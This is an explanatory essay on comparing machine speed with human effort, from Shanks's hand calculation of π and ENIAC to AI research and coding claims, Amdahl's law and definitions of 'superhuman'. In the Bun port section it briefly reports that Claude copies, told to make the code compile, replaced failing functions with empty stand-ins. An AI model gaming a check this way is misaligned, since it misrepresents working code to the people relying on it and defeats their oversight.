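# Comparing machine speed with human effort, and what "superhuman" means

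## What is compared when machine time is set against human labour

People often describe what a machine can do by giving the time that people would need for the same work, as in "it did in hours what takes a team years". The US Army described its first electronic computer this way in 1946, and people now describe AI systems this way, sometimes to argue that a system is superhuman or more intelligent than any person. Such a comparison can refer to at least three different quantities, and drawing a conclusion about intelligence from any of them requires a separate argument.

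Calculating π is a convenient first case because a Victorian schoolmaster did it by hand, an early computer did it a century later with the same formula, and enough records survive to work out most of the numbers.

### Shanks and ENIAC

William Shanks ran a boarding school in the northeast of England and calculated in what he called "scanty intervals of leisure". He began at the end of 1850, according to Hayes (2014), a science writer who tried to reconstruct the work. Shanks had 530 decimal places by January 1853 and 607 that spring. He then left the problem alone for twenty years and came back in 1873 to extend it to 707. He used a formula that John Machin discovered in 1706:

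π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239), where arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 + …

The arctangent of x can be written as an infinite sum whose terms shrink quickly when x is small. In the series for 1/5, each term is less than a twenty-fifth the size of the one before, so each adds about 1.4 decimal places of accuracy. Shanks calculated 506 terms of that series, each to 709 decimal places.

Only the first 527 of William Shanks's 707 decimal places of π are correct. In 1944 D. F. Ferguson calculated π with a different formula and found a disagreement at the 528th place, which MacTutor's *William Shanks* attributes to two terms that Shanks left out. Hayes tested possible slips against the wrong digits and concluded instead that Shanks probably dropped a single zero while copying out a repeating decimal, then five digits in another term, and made at least two more mistakes that nobody has explained.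 All of these mistakes date from March or April 1853. Shanks extended the calculation in 1873 using the faulty figures, so the last 180 digits are worthless.

ENIAC (the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer) was a room-sized machine with over 17,000 vacuum tubes, which the US Army had ordered to calculate artillery tables. Over the Labor Day weekend of 1949, it calculated π to 2,037 places in 70 hours. The mathematician Brian Shelburne, who wrote a simulator to work out how the program must have run, describes the calculation in *The Eniac and Pi* (Wittenberg University, 2013). ENIAC spent most of the 70 hours punching and reading cards, because its internal storage could hold only 200 digits and it had to punch out intermediate results and read them back in.

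That makes 29 digits an hour for ENIAC. Shanks's rate depends on which hours and which digits are counted, and there seems to be no record of the hours he worked. His own phrase suggests an hour or two a day, but according to the reference site BookOfProofs, he calculated new digits all morning. The last two rows below are therefore assumptions.

| What counts as Shanks's time | Hours | Digits counted | Digits per hour | ENIAC's rate divided by his |
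|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clock, end of 1850 to 1873 | about 197,000 | 707 published | 0.0036 | about 8,100 |
| The clock, end of 1850 to January 1853 | about 18,000 | 527 correct | 0.029 | about 1,000 |
| Four hours every day in that second period | about 3,000 | 527 correct | 0.17 | about 170 |
| Two hours every day in that second period | about 1,500 | 527 correct | 0.35 | about 80 |

The first row would make a headline ("twenty years of work in a weekend"), but it is the worst of the four comparisons. It counts two decades as labour, though Shanks was also doing other things in that time, and it includes digits he got wrong.

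Digits per hour is a poor unit. Twice as many digits take twice as many terms, each twice as long, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. The online notebook dhmunro repeats a claim that Leonhard Euler once worked out 20 digits of π in an hour. If so, Euler produced digits at two-thirds of ENIAC's rate, which is absurd as a comparison of their speeds. At Euler's pace, the square rule gives about 700 hours for 527 digits and about 10,000 for 2,037. The 700 hours come to about an hour a day over Shanks's first two years, so the low guesses about his labour look reasonable, though Euler may well have had a better formula. The same rule implies that ENIAC could have computed Shanks's 527 digits in about five hours. On equal tasks, then, the last three ratios in the table ought to be nearly four times as large.

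### When "computer" was a job

Shanks expected his digits to add little to his fame as a mathematician, "though it might as a Computer". The word meant a person who did arithmetic, and kept that meaning for another century. Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) begins its history of the occupation in 1757, when Alexis-Claude Clairaut divided the calculations for the return of Halley's comet among himself and two friends. By the late nineteenth century the Harvard Observatory had a team of women computers, whom it could pay less than half what men earned. Most women computers never rose above that role, according to the article, although one at AT&T named Pero became an engineer. In the 1940s the Army's laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, employed about 200 computers to prepare its artillery tables.

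Employers who buy calculation by the hour need a unit for it. One wartime contractor used "kilogirl" for 1,000 hours of women's calculation, and an astronomer spoke of "girl-years". When machines arrived, mathematicians rated their power in girl-years too, according to a reviewer in The New Atlantis. According to the War Department's announcement of ENIAC (1946), the machine's first problem "would have required 100 man-years of trained computer's work", and ENIAC finished it in two weeks, including two hours of electronic computing. IBM told customers in an advertisement, reproduced in Global Nerdy's *Old IBM Ad*, that its electronic calculator was so fast that using it on many complex problems was like having "150 EXTRA Engineers".

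### Clock hours and working hours

To read claims of this kind one needs five terms.

- *Elapsed time* is the time on the clock between the start and the end of a piece of work. For ENIAC's π it was 70 hours.
- *Labour time* is the working hours that people put in, added over everyone involved. Four people who each work 70 hours put in 280 person-hours.
- The *speed ratio* is the time people need for a task divided by the time a machine needs for the same task at the same quality. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours over a 60-second shell trajectory, and a mechanical analogue machine took 15 minutes, according to the American Physical Society, which gives a ratio of 80.
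- *Serial work* is work in which each step needs the result of the one before, so that extra workers do not shorten it. In long division nobody can find the next digit without the last remainder.
- *Parallel work* is work that people can split into pieces and do at the same time. One person can sum Machin's series for 1/5 while another sums the series for 1/239.

The War Department's figures mix labour time with elapsed time. A hundred person-years is labour time, about 200,000 working hours at 2,000 a year. Two weeks is elapsed time, and two hours is the elapsed time of one part of the job. Dividing 200,000 by the two hours gives a ratio of 100,000, while dividing it by the 336 clock hours in two weeks gives about 600. But the Army had about 200 human computers. If they could have shared the problem out perfectly, they would have finished in half a year, which makes ENIAC only 13 times faster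 in elapsed time. If the problem had been entirely serial, only one of them could have worked on it at a time, and it would have taken a century, which makes ENIAC about 2,600 times faster.

How long people would take depends not only on the number of person-years but also on how much of the work can be done in parallel. Hand calculation could often be divided this way to a large degree. After the Revolution, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had about eighty human computers producing mathematical tables, and PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society* puts the time they needed at nearly six years, which is up to 480 person-years of labour.

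Parts of the π program had to be done in sequence, however many staff were available. *An ENIAC determination of π and e* (Reitwiesner, 1950) reported the result, and a passage from the paper posted in a forum thread, *ENIAC's 75th anniversary*, describes the procedure. The operators had to feed the cards with the remainders from one group of digits back into the reader before ENIAC could start on the next group. A fast machine has its clearest advantage in serial work like this, because hiring more people would not speed it up.

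### Components, tasks and labour

The comparisons so far have been of finished work. Another kind compares individual parts, such as neurons and circuits. It is the easiest comparison to make and gives the largest numbers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) estimates that signals cross a synapse (the junction between two neurons) about 100 times a second on average. ENIAC's clock ran at 100,000 pulses a second, according to another press release, the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946). By component speed, this 1946 machine was about a thousand times faster than a brain.

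But a brain has many components working at once. Bostrom estimated its total capacity in two ways. For the upper figure, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, by 100 signals a second, by about 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10^17 operations a second. The lower figure, 10^14, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started with the retina because engineers know how to reproduce part of what it does. Moravec worked out how much computing robot vision needs to detect edges as the retina does, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. The gap comes from redundancy. If large pools of neurons have to fire together to get a signal through, counting every synapse overstates what the brain computes.

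Even the lower figure is 20 billion times ENIAC's 5,000 additions a second. A ten-digit addition is not quite the operation Bostrom had in mind, and ENIAC could do several at once, but neither point matters much at this scale. It is therefore true both that ENIAC was a thousand times faster than a brain and that it was billions of times less powerful.

Computing capacity is also different from ability. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence "requires software as well as hardware", and by software he meant a suitable initial architecture, the right learning rules, and a rich supply of sensory input to learn from. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008. In a postscript of October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, had passed it, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence seemed to have occurred.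 This fits his view that fast enough hardware would not be sufficient, but it is limited evidence, because the true requirement could lie nearer 10^17 and he had allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would get to use such machines.

The π calculation is a cleaner demonstration because the hardware stayed the same. An engineer named Ablovatskii programmed an Intel 4040, a chip from 1974, to compute 2,035 digits. Lewis reports in *Engineer Programs Four-Bit 4040 Microprocessor to Calculate Pi Faster Than the ENIAC* that the first version would have taken an estimated 14.5 years. After many rewrites, the program finished in about 69.5 hours, roughly 1,800 times faster than that estimate and just under ENIAC's time.

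Time per task is therefore the more useful comparison, and the speed ratio measures it. The ratio reflects hardware, software and the handling of punched cards, as long as the human and the machine do the same task to the same quality.

Labour saved is a separate measure from speed, because machines need labour too. *Even Before I Was Born* (Petzold, 2008) quotes a 1952 textbook by Raymond Wilder that credited ENIAC's digits to "the voluntary week-end work of four operators". If all four stayed for the full 70 hours, they put in 280 person-hours. A person working at Euler's pace would need 10,000 hours to compute the same digits, so ENIAC was about 140 times as fast but reduced the labour by a factor of about 36. That factor is smaller if one includes the evenings or weekends that Reitwiesner spent on planning and programming. Which ratio matters depends on whether the aim is to reduce a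 wage bill, as it might be for a factory owner, or to get results sooner, as it would be for a general waiting for artillery tables.

### Three claims

Someone who says a machine did years of work in hours may be making any of three claims, or may lead listeners to believe one that the evidence does not support.

1. The machine is faster at the task, which means that its speed ratio is above 1.
2. The machine is superhuman at the task: under stated conditions, it does this one task better than a stated reference group, which might be average adults, experts, the best individual or humanity as a whole.
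3. The machine is superhumanly intelligent: it has greater ability than the best humans in practically every intellectual field.

For ENIAC's calculation of π, the first claim is true by every reckoning above. The second is also true if the comparison is with people using pencil and paper. SciLogs' *A Slice of π* gives Shanks's 527 digits as the largest calculation before the desk calculator, and ENIAC produced nearly four times as many.

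The third is false. The mathematician John von Neumann raised the question of computing the constants π and e to many decimal places. Reitwiesner records that von Neumann wanted a statistical measure of how random the digits were and suggested which formulas to use. Reitwiesner turned one of these, dating from 1706, into a program, and ENIAC did the arithmetic. Reitwiesner then noticed that the digits of e kept closer to equal frequencies than would be expected by chance. The War Department, which sponsored ENIAC, told the press at the time that the machine "cannot do creative thinking" and that mathematicians would be in more demand than ever.

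A bigger speed ratio would not have changed the answer. Hayes points out that an ordinary laptop computes hundreds of digits of π in microseconds, which makes it hundreds of millions of times faster than ENIAC at Shanks's task. That extra speed still doesn't support the third claim, because a program that computes π does only one thing. Anyone arguing from speed to superhuman intelligence has to start with a machine that already has a wide range of abilities, and then show what speed adds to them.

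## What a claim of "years of work in hours" leaves out

AI systems can do far more kinds of work than ENIAC could, but people still describe them by the labour they replace. *Kosmos* (2025), a paper on an AI system that searches literature and analyses data, gives a typical example. Collaborators reported that a single run of up to 12 hours did as much as six months of their own research. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ported half a million lines of code in 11 days and thinks three people would have needed about a year. What such figures show about intelligence depends on what each of the two times includes and whether both cover the same job.

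### What belongs in each time

The human figure is often the length of a whole project, including dead ends, waiting (for equipment, funding or cell cultures), other duties, and months spent working out what to ask. Some of this belongs in the comparison. Dead ends are part of solving a problem when nobody knows the answer, so a machine that avoids them has saved real work. Waiting counts as elapsed time but not as labour time. The time spent finding the question counts only if the machine had to find it too.

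The machine figure leaves out more, because it usually counts only running time. It excludes the months developers spend training a model on text that millions of people wrote. This is normally fair, because training serves every later task, much as schooling does for a person, and nobody adds an expert's schooling to the human figure. It is unfair if the answer was in the training data. The machine figure should always include the time spent preparing for the specific task (collecting documents and writing instructions, for example), supervising the run, and checking the results.

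The effect of running many copies of a program needs to be considered separately. If a hundred copies run at the same time for an hour, the elapsed time is one hour and the machine time is a hundred hours. Comparing that one hour with one person's hundred hours mostly measures the effect of having a hundred workers.

Suppose an analyst needs 100 hours to write a report, and a machine writes one of the same quality in one hour. The machine is 100 times as fast as the analyst. But someone also spends four hours assembling the documents and five checking the result, so the whole job takes ten hours and the gain is tenfold. Nine of those hours are human, so labour falls by a factor of about 11. Making the machine another ten times faster would raise the overall gain only to about 11, while halving the human hours would raise it to about 18.

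The speed ratio is also defined only for work of the same quality. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in *Kosmos* reports to be accurate. A scientist who got a report with one wrong statement in five would have to find the errors before relying on any of it, and the 12 hours don't include that checking. The collaborators also estimated the six months themselves, after seeing the output.

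It also matters whether the people used their best method. ENIAC's lead over pencil and paper was much bigger than its lead over a skilled operator with a desk calculator. Today's equivalent of that operator is an expert with ordinary software, or one who uses an AI system for the parts it does well. A comparison with unaided manual work may be true but irrelevant to anyone choosing how to get the work done.

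### Years of research against days of search

In February 2025 the BBC reported that an AI system from Google had solved in two days a problem about superbugs that had taken microbiologists a decade. The microbiologists, José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London, study capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), stretches of DNA that travel between bacteria in virus-like shells and can carry genes that make their hosts more dangerous. The same islands turn up in very different species, which is odd because the viruses whose parts they use usually infect only a narrow range. Penadés's group found that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter.

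The group had not yet published this when it asked Google's system the question. The system takes a research goal and returns hypotheses with citations. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes the task as hypothesizing how cf-PICIs exist across bacterial species. The system's leading hypothesis matched the group's.

The system and the microbiologists had done different jobs, though. According to the BBC, the decade included several years of experiments to prove the idea, and the system did no experiments. The microbiologists had also identified the question, and in 2023 they had published a paper showing that islands of this kind take tails from viruses. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had been given that paper. Penadés told the magazine that the system had put together pieces that were all already in print but scattered. He was still impressed,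 and his group told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work.

That claim about dead ends is plausible, but it doesn't give a speed ratio, because nobody seems to have measured how long another expert would take to reach the hypothesis given the same question and papers. The expert might take two weeks or two years, or might never reach it.

Anthropic made a similar claim in September 2026, and more of the process is on record in this case. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA sequence database for 21 hours, found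 more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or even months. An agent noticed that one of the genes sat beside a row of short repeats like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

If the expert's share is three months, or about 500 working hours, the agents' 21-hour run was about 24 times faster. But 950 agents running for 21 hours put in nearly 20,000 agent-hours, so if all of them ran throughout, each agent was about forty times slower than the expert. If 950 experts could have divided the search perfectly, they would have finished in about half an hour. Copies are so useful in practice because no laboratory could hire 950 experts for half an hour, but this is an advantage in numbers and price. The comparison is unfair to the agents if an expert would never look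 at 200,000 genes as thoroughly as they did, because they then did a bigger job than the one in the estimate.

The 21 hours also exclude the time Anthropic's staff spent writing the instructions beforehand and the time human scientists spent carrying out all the laboratory experiments afterwards. The company had formed the research group in the spring. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* overstated the claim by changing "weeks or even months" to months and calling the system a tool, though nobody yet knows its function.

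Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes for four years. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he said that Anthropic's finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. According to The Insider's Russian summary of the same report, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022. More than a year ago, his group identified the associated RNA molecules using data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents had located on their own. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of manuscripts about the enzymes to Claude.

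Four years divided by 21 hours is about 1,700, but this ratio compares the length of a research programme with the length of one search. If the drafts did reach the model in some form, the ratio is meaningless, because part of the Copenhagen group's labour belongs on the machine's side of the comparison. Anthropic denies that they did, saying that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company accepts that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme, but claims priority for the repeats and an additional protein.

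If Anthropic is right about the training data, its agents independently reached something close to a specialist group's unpublished work. That would be good evidence of ability, and better than the 21 hours. Outsiders can't yet check it, and the results are in a preprint that other scientists have not reviewed.

### Checking and supervising

Research claims are hard to analyze because nobody defined the task in advance. GDPval, a set of tests from OpenAI, has defined tasks, taken from the work of professionals in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models of the time were approaching the experts in the quality of the finished documents. OpenAI said that the models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. It added that these figures cover only the model's running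 time and the price of using it, and leave out the human oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a real workplace needs.

The paper itself is more careful and considers models "when paired with human oversight". How much oversight matters is easy to see with some assumed numbers. Let an expert need *H* hours for a task, the model *M* hours, and a proper check of the model's work *R* hours. The expert accepts the result with probability *w*, and otherwise does the task from scratch. The expected time is

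*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

With *H* = 7, a model 100 times faster (*M* = 0.07), a two-hour check and a 40% chance of acceptance, the total is about 6.3 hours, a gain of only 12%. Newer models presumably succeed more often. At a 90% chance of acceptance, the gain is 2.5-fold, and even a model that never failed would give only about 3.4-fold if people still spent two hours checking. An expert who repairs a poor draft instead of starting again would save more time than the formula gives. But the big savings come when people trust the model enough to check less, and that depends much more on its reliability than on its speed.

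Checking can also be automated extensively, as in the port mentioned at the start of this section. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product, as he discloses.

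The old code had 535,496 lines. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days. In a typical one, one copy of Claude wrote or fixed code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and changing them when they went wrong. Early on, the copies kept undoing one another's changes. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins.

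Sumner thinks porting the code by hand would have taken three engineers who knew it about a year. He doesn't give his own hours, so the second row below is based on an assumed ten hours a day. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Human time | Time with Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One year on the clock | 11 days on the clock | 33 |
| Three person-years, 6,000 hours | One engineer, 110 hours | 55 |
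| Three person-years, 6,000 hours | 64 copies for 11 days, 16,900 hours at most | 0.36 or more |

Here too, a single copy may have been no faster than an engineer, although not all 64 copies ran the whole time. The labour saving is very large on any reasonable guess about Sumner's hours. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, probably less than the cost of employing three engineers for a year.

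The port's quality was high by the available measure, Bun's own test suite. The suite makes over a million checks, and because it is written in a third language, it worked on both the old version and the new one. The port passed all of it. Sumner later counted 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed, and the team put the code through 11 rounds of automated security review after merging it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June. Other users had to wait longer. Willison (2026), a programmer who checked his own copy of Claude Code, noted that the latest public release of Bun was still the one from 12 May.

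A human team would have had the same test suite, so leaving out the years spent building it does not distort the ratio. But the ratio does not apply to a project without such tests, where people would have to write them or read a million lines of new code.

The estimate of human time is the less reliable part of the comparison because it is one engineer's guess and assumes that the team would have done everything by hand. Sumner wanted the new code to look as if a program had translated it, and a team might have written such a program for the routine parts. He also says that the team would never have spent a year on the port and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The port therefore didn't save anyone a year of work, though that doesn't make it less valuable.

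### Amdahl's law

Sumner's log also shows where the 11 days went. On 4 May, the first full day, the copies of Claude committed nearly 800,000 lines, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner writes that "absolutely none of it worked yet". Sorting out the dependencies between parts of the code revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, and when the full tests first ran, 972 test files failed. Nearly all the remaining time went on making the code compile and pass the tests. If the copies had produced the first day's lines instantly, the port would still have taken ten days.

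A short formula covers all cases of this kind. It carries the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Let the whole job take one unit of time at first. A machine speeds up a fraction *p* of the job by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone. The rest still takes 1 − *p*. The faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The whole job therefore takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and the overall gain *S* is the old time divided by the new:

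*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 100, the new time is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, so the job runs about 4.8 times faster. As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* approaches 0 and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which here is 5, so speeding up the same 80% of the work can't make the job more than 5 times faster.

| Share of the job that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
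|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When half of a job still takes as long as before, the whole job takes about as long with a machine that does the rest ten times faster as with one that does it a hundred times faster. The difference becomes large only when almost none of the job depends on people or physical processes that still run at the old pace.

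Protein design is a realistic example of the 80% row. Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target has historically taken months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, and laboratory tests of the designs still take weeks, regardless of the software used. If design takes 12 weeks and testing takes three, design is 80% of the job. A system that designs a hundred times faster would cut the total from 15 weeks to a little over three. A fast-thinking mind that has to wait for experiments would face the same limit.

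Office work has the same structure. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) describes a system that drafts the applications drug companies file before testing a new drug in people. The system cut drafting time by about 97%, making drafting roughly 33 times faster, but experts still had to clarify, complete and correct the draft. If drafting were half of the work on an application, the whole application would be finished about 1.9 times faster. The 97% is a good result, but it applies only to drafting, so a company that used it to plan filing dates would set them too early.

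To include the preparation and checking that a machine makes necessary, add another term, *h*, for new human work as a share of the original time:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* + *h*)

In the 100-hour report example, the machine does all of the original work, so *p* = 1. With *s* = 100 and *h* = 0.09, *S* = 1/(0.01 + 0.09) = 10, as before. If *h* is large enough, *S* falls below 1 and the machine makes the job slower.

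Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, which is its main weakness. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with a bigger computer usually take on bigger problems. A laboratory that can test a hundred protein designs in one batch gets much more out of the same three weeks once designs take little effort to produce. People can also reorganize the slow part, or drop it. The law's limit applies only if the way of working doesn't change, so a gain above the limit is a sign that someone has changed the work.

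### Developers' output with AI

Software is a good place to test this, because AI systems now write much of the code and companies keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues review before it is merged into the codebase. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

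The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred version of this method estimates that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, with continued use. Two other methods estimated average gains after adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. It is therefore clearer that AI raised output than by how much. He and colleagues also regard the company, which did not limit spending on AI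 tools, as a near-best case.

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. In Amdahl's formula, *p* is the share of people's *time* that the machine speeds up, and writing code takes up only part of a developer's time. Using 0.9 for *p* would therefore be a mistake, and would predict a rise in output of up to tenfold. The measured gains fit this. If AI had made writing code instantaneous, a gain of 1.46 would mean that writing used to take about a third of developers' time, and a gain of 2.09 about half. Writing isn't instantaneous, so either the true share is higher or the machine's speed ratio is modest once it includes the time people spend directing the machine.

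The rest of the work, including review, grew with the number of changes. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. If each reviewer had kept handling the same number of pull requests, total output could have grown by only half. AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

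The number of merged pull requests grew more because the company changed how it reviewed them. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The study found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse, which suggests that quality did not suddenly drop, but this is weak evidence about slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. Part of the gain may therefore have come from doing less human review, and the count of merged pull requests can't show how much.

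The extra pull requests seem to reflect additional work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and those for features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. But He and colleagues caution that these figures don't measure the added code's value. Users gain nothing until the changes reach them in a release, which also takes planning and testing. If coding were a third of the work behind a release and AI made it three times faster, releases would come only about 1.3 times as often, by Amdahl's formula.

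## What "superhuman" can mean

Nobody can check a claim that a machine is superhuman at a task until whoever makes it has stated four things:

- the *reference group*: which people the machine beats, from average adults up to humanity as a whole
- the *range of tasks*, which might be a single board game or nearly everything people do with their minds
- the *conditions*: how much time each side has, which tools it may use and what information it gets
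- the *margin*: how much better the machine is, and how reliably.

A headline that leaves one of these out invites readers to assume the most impressive version.

### A calculator, a chess program and a translator

A pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers almost instantly. It beats everyone alive in a contest lasting a few seconds, but given an hour and some paper, any careful adult will also get the right answer, with time to check it. Whether the calculator counts as superhuman therefore depends almost entirely on the conditions. Its range of tasks is tiny in either case, which is why its lead impresses nobody. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by performance and generality, and it lists calculator software at Level 0, "No AI", with no performance rank, however well the software multiplies.

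The rules of chess fix the task and most of the conditions, so doubt about a superhuman claim is mainly about the margin of victory. IBM's Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, and a later version beat him 3½–2½ in 1997 (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, *Leveling the Playing Field*, 2019). Winning by one point over six games is weak evidence that a machine is better than the best human player. Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue at the 99th percentile of skilled adults and reserve their superhuman level for programs such as Stockfish, a later chess engine.

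Reliability is also part of the margin. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks whether a chess program that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur would count as good at chess. Something similar happened in Dota 2, a video game for teams of five. OpenAI's program beat the world champions in April 2019, then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of its competitive games. But one team beat it ten times in a row, presumably because the players had found a weakness. The program was superhuman if the test is beating the champions, but not if it has to beat everyone who has had a chance to study it.

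Suppose a professional translator needs eight hours for a 2,000-word contract and makes one serious error, while a machine needs ten seconds and makes five. We can't calculate a speed ratio because the quality differs. The machine is the better choice if the client needs the text within an hour, since the translator could deliver only 250 words by then, but the translator is better if the client can wait until tomorrow. Eight translators could split the contract and finish it within the hour, perhaps with some inconsistent terminology, so under that deadline the machine does better than one professional but worse than a team. It might do better than the average bilingual adult under any deadline.

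### Definitions, and where speed comes into them

The statistician I. J. Good gave one of the earliest definitions in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. This definition requires the machine to far outperform even the best individual at every intellectual activity. The breadth matters to Good's argument because designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. The definition sets no time condition, and Good doesn't seem to have thought that speed was the hard part. He wrote that machines were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative. He expected that computer pulses could be a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought it fairly probable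 that an ultraintelligent machine would have to do an enormous number of things in parallel.

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" across nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creative work in science among them. The definition doesn't mention speed, but speed matters in how he applies it. He excludes companies and the scientific community, partly because they are not intellects and partly because a single brain does better in many fields. His example is that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. It fails at this because it is slow, and given a year to reply, it would answer most hard questions better than any one person. He also used "weak superintelligence" (later "speed superintelligence", as opposed to "quality superintelligence") for an intellect with about the same abilities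 as a human brain but much faster. It isn't obvious that such an intellect would be "much smarter" than anyone.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced a single threshold with levels. They wanted a common vocabulary for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they loosely describe as AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

| Level | Performance | Examples that do one kind of task |
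|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for a test of written English excludes people who can't read it. A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A system that was superhuman at 40 tasks out of 100 and competent at the other 60 would rate as a "Competent AGI". The table doesn't include time, and the same system could move up a level if the testers gave everyone less time.

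The other conditions are also partly unsettled. AlphaFold is in the top row because it predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. The comparison is with scientists who have only the sequence, though a scientist with a laboratory can measure the shape. Morris and colleagues do not decide whether the people in a test may use tools. They suggest that the answer depends on the task. For example, a test of whether a self-driving car is safe enough should compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids, because it would replace those drivers.

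Critics have concentrated on the range of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider "narrow" and "general" too few categories and propose five degrees of generality. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a worse problem with definitions of this type is that whoever makes the claim also chooses the tasks. A company could reach any level by picking a suitable test. Morris and colleagues partly addressed this by proposing that testers keep adding tasks that a system's designers had not seen, but they did not build such a test or decide what share of the tasks a system must pass.

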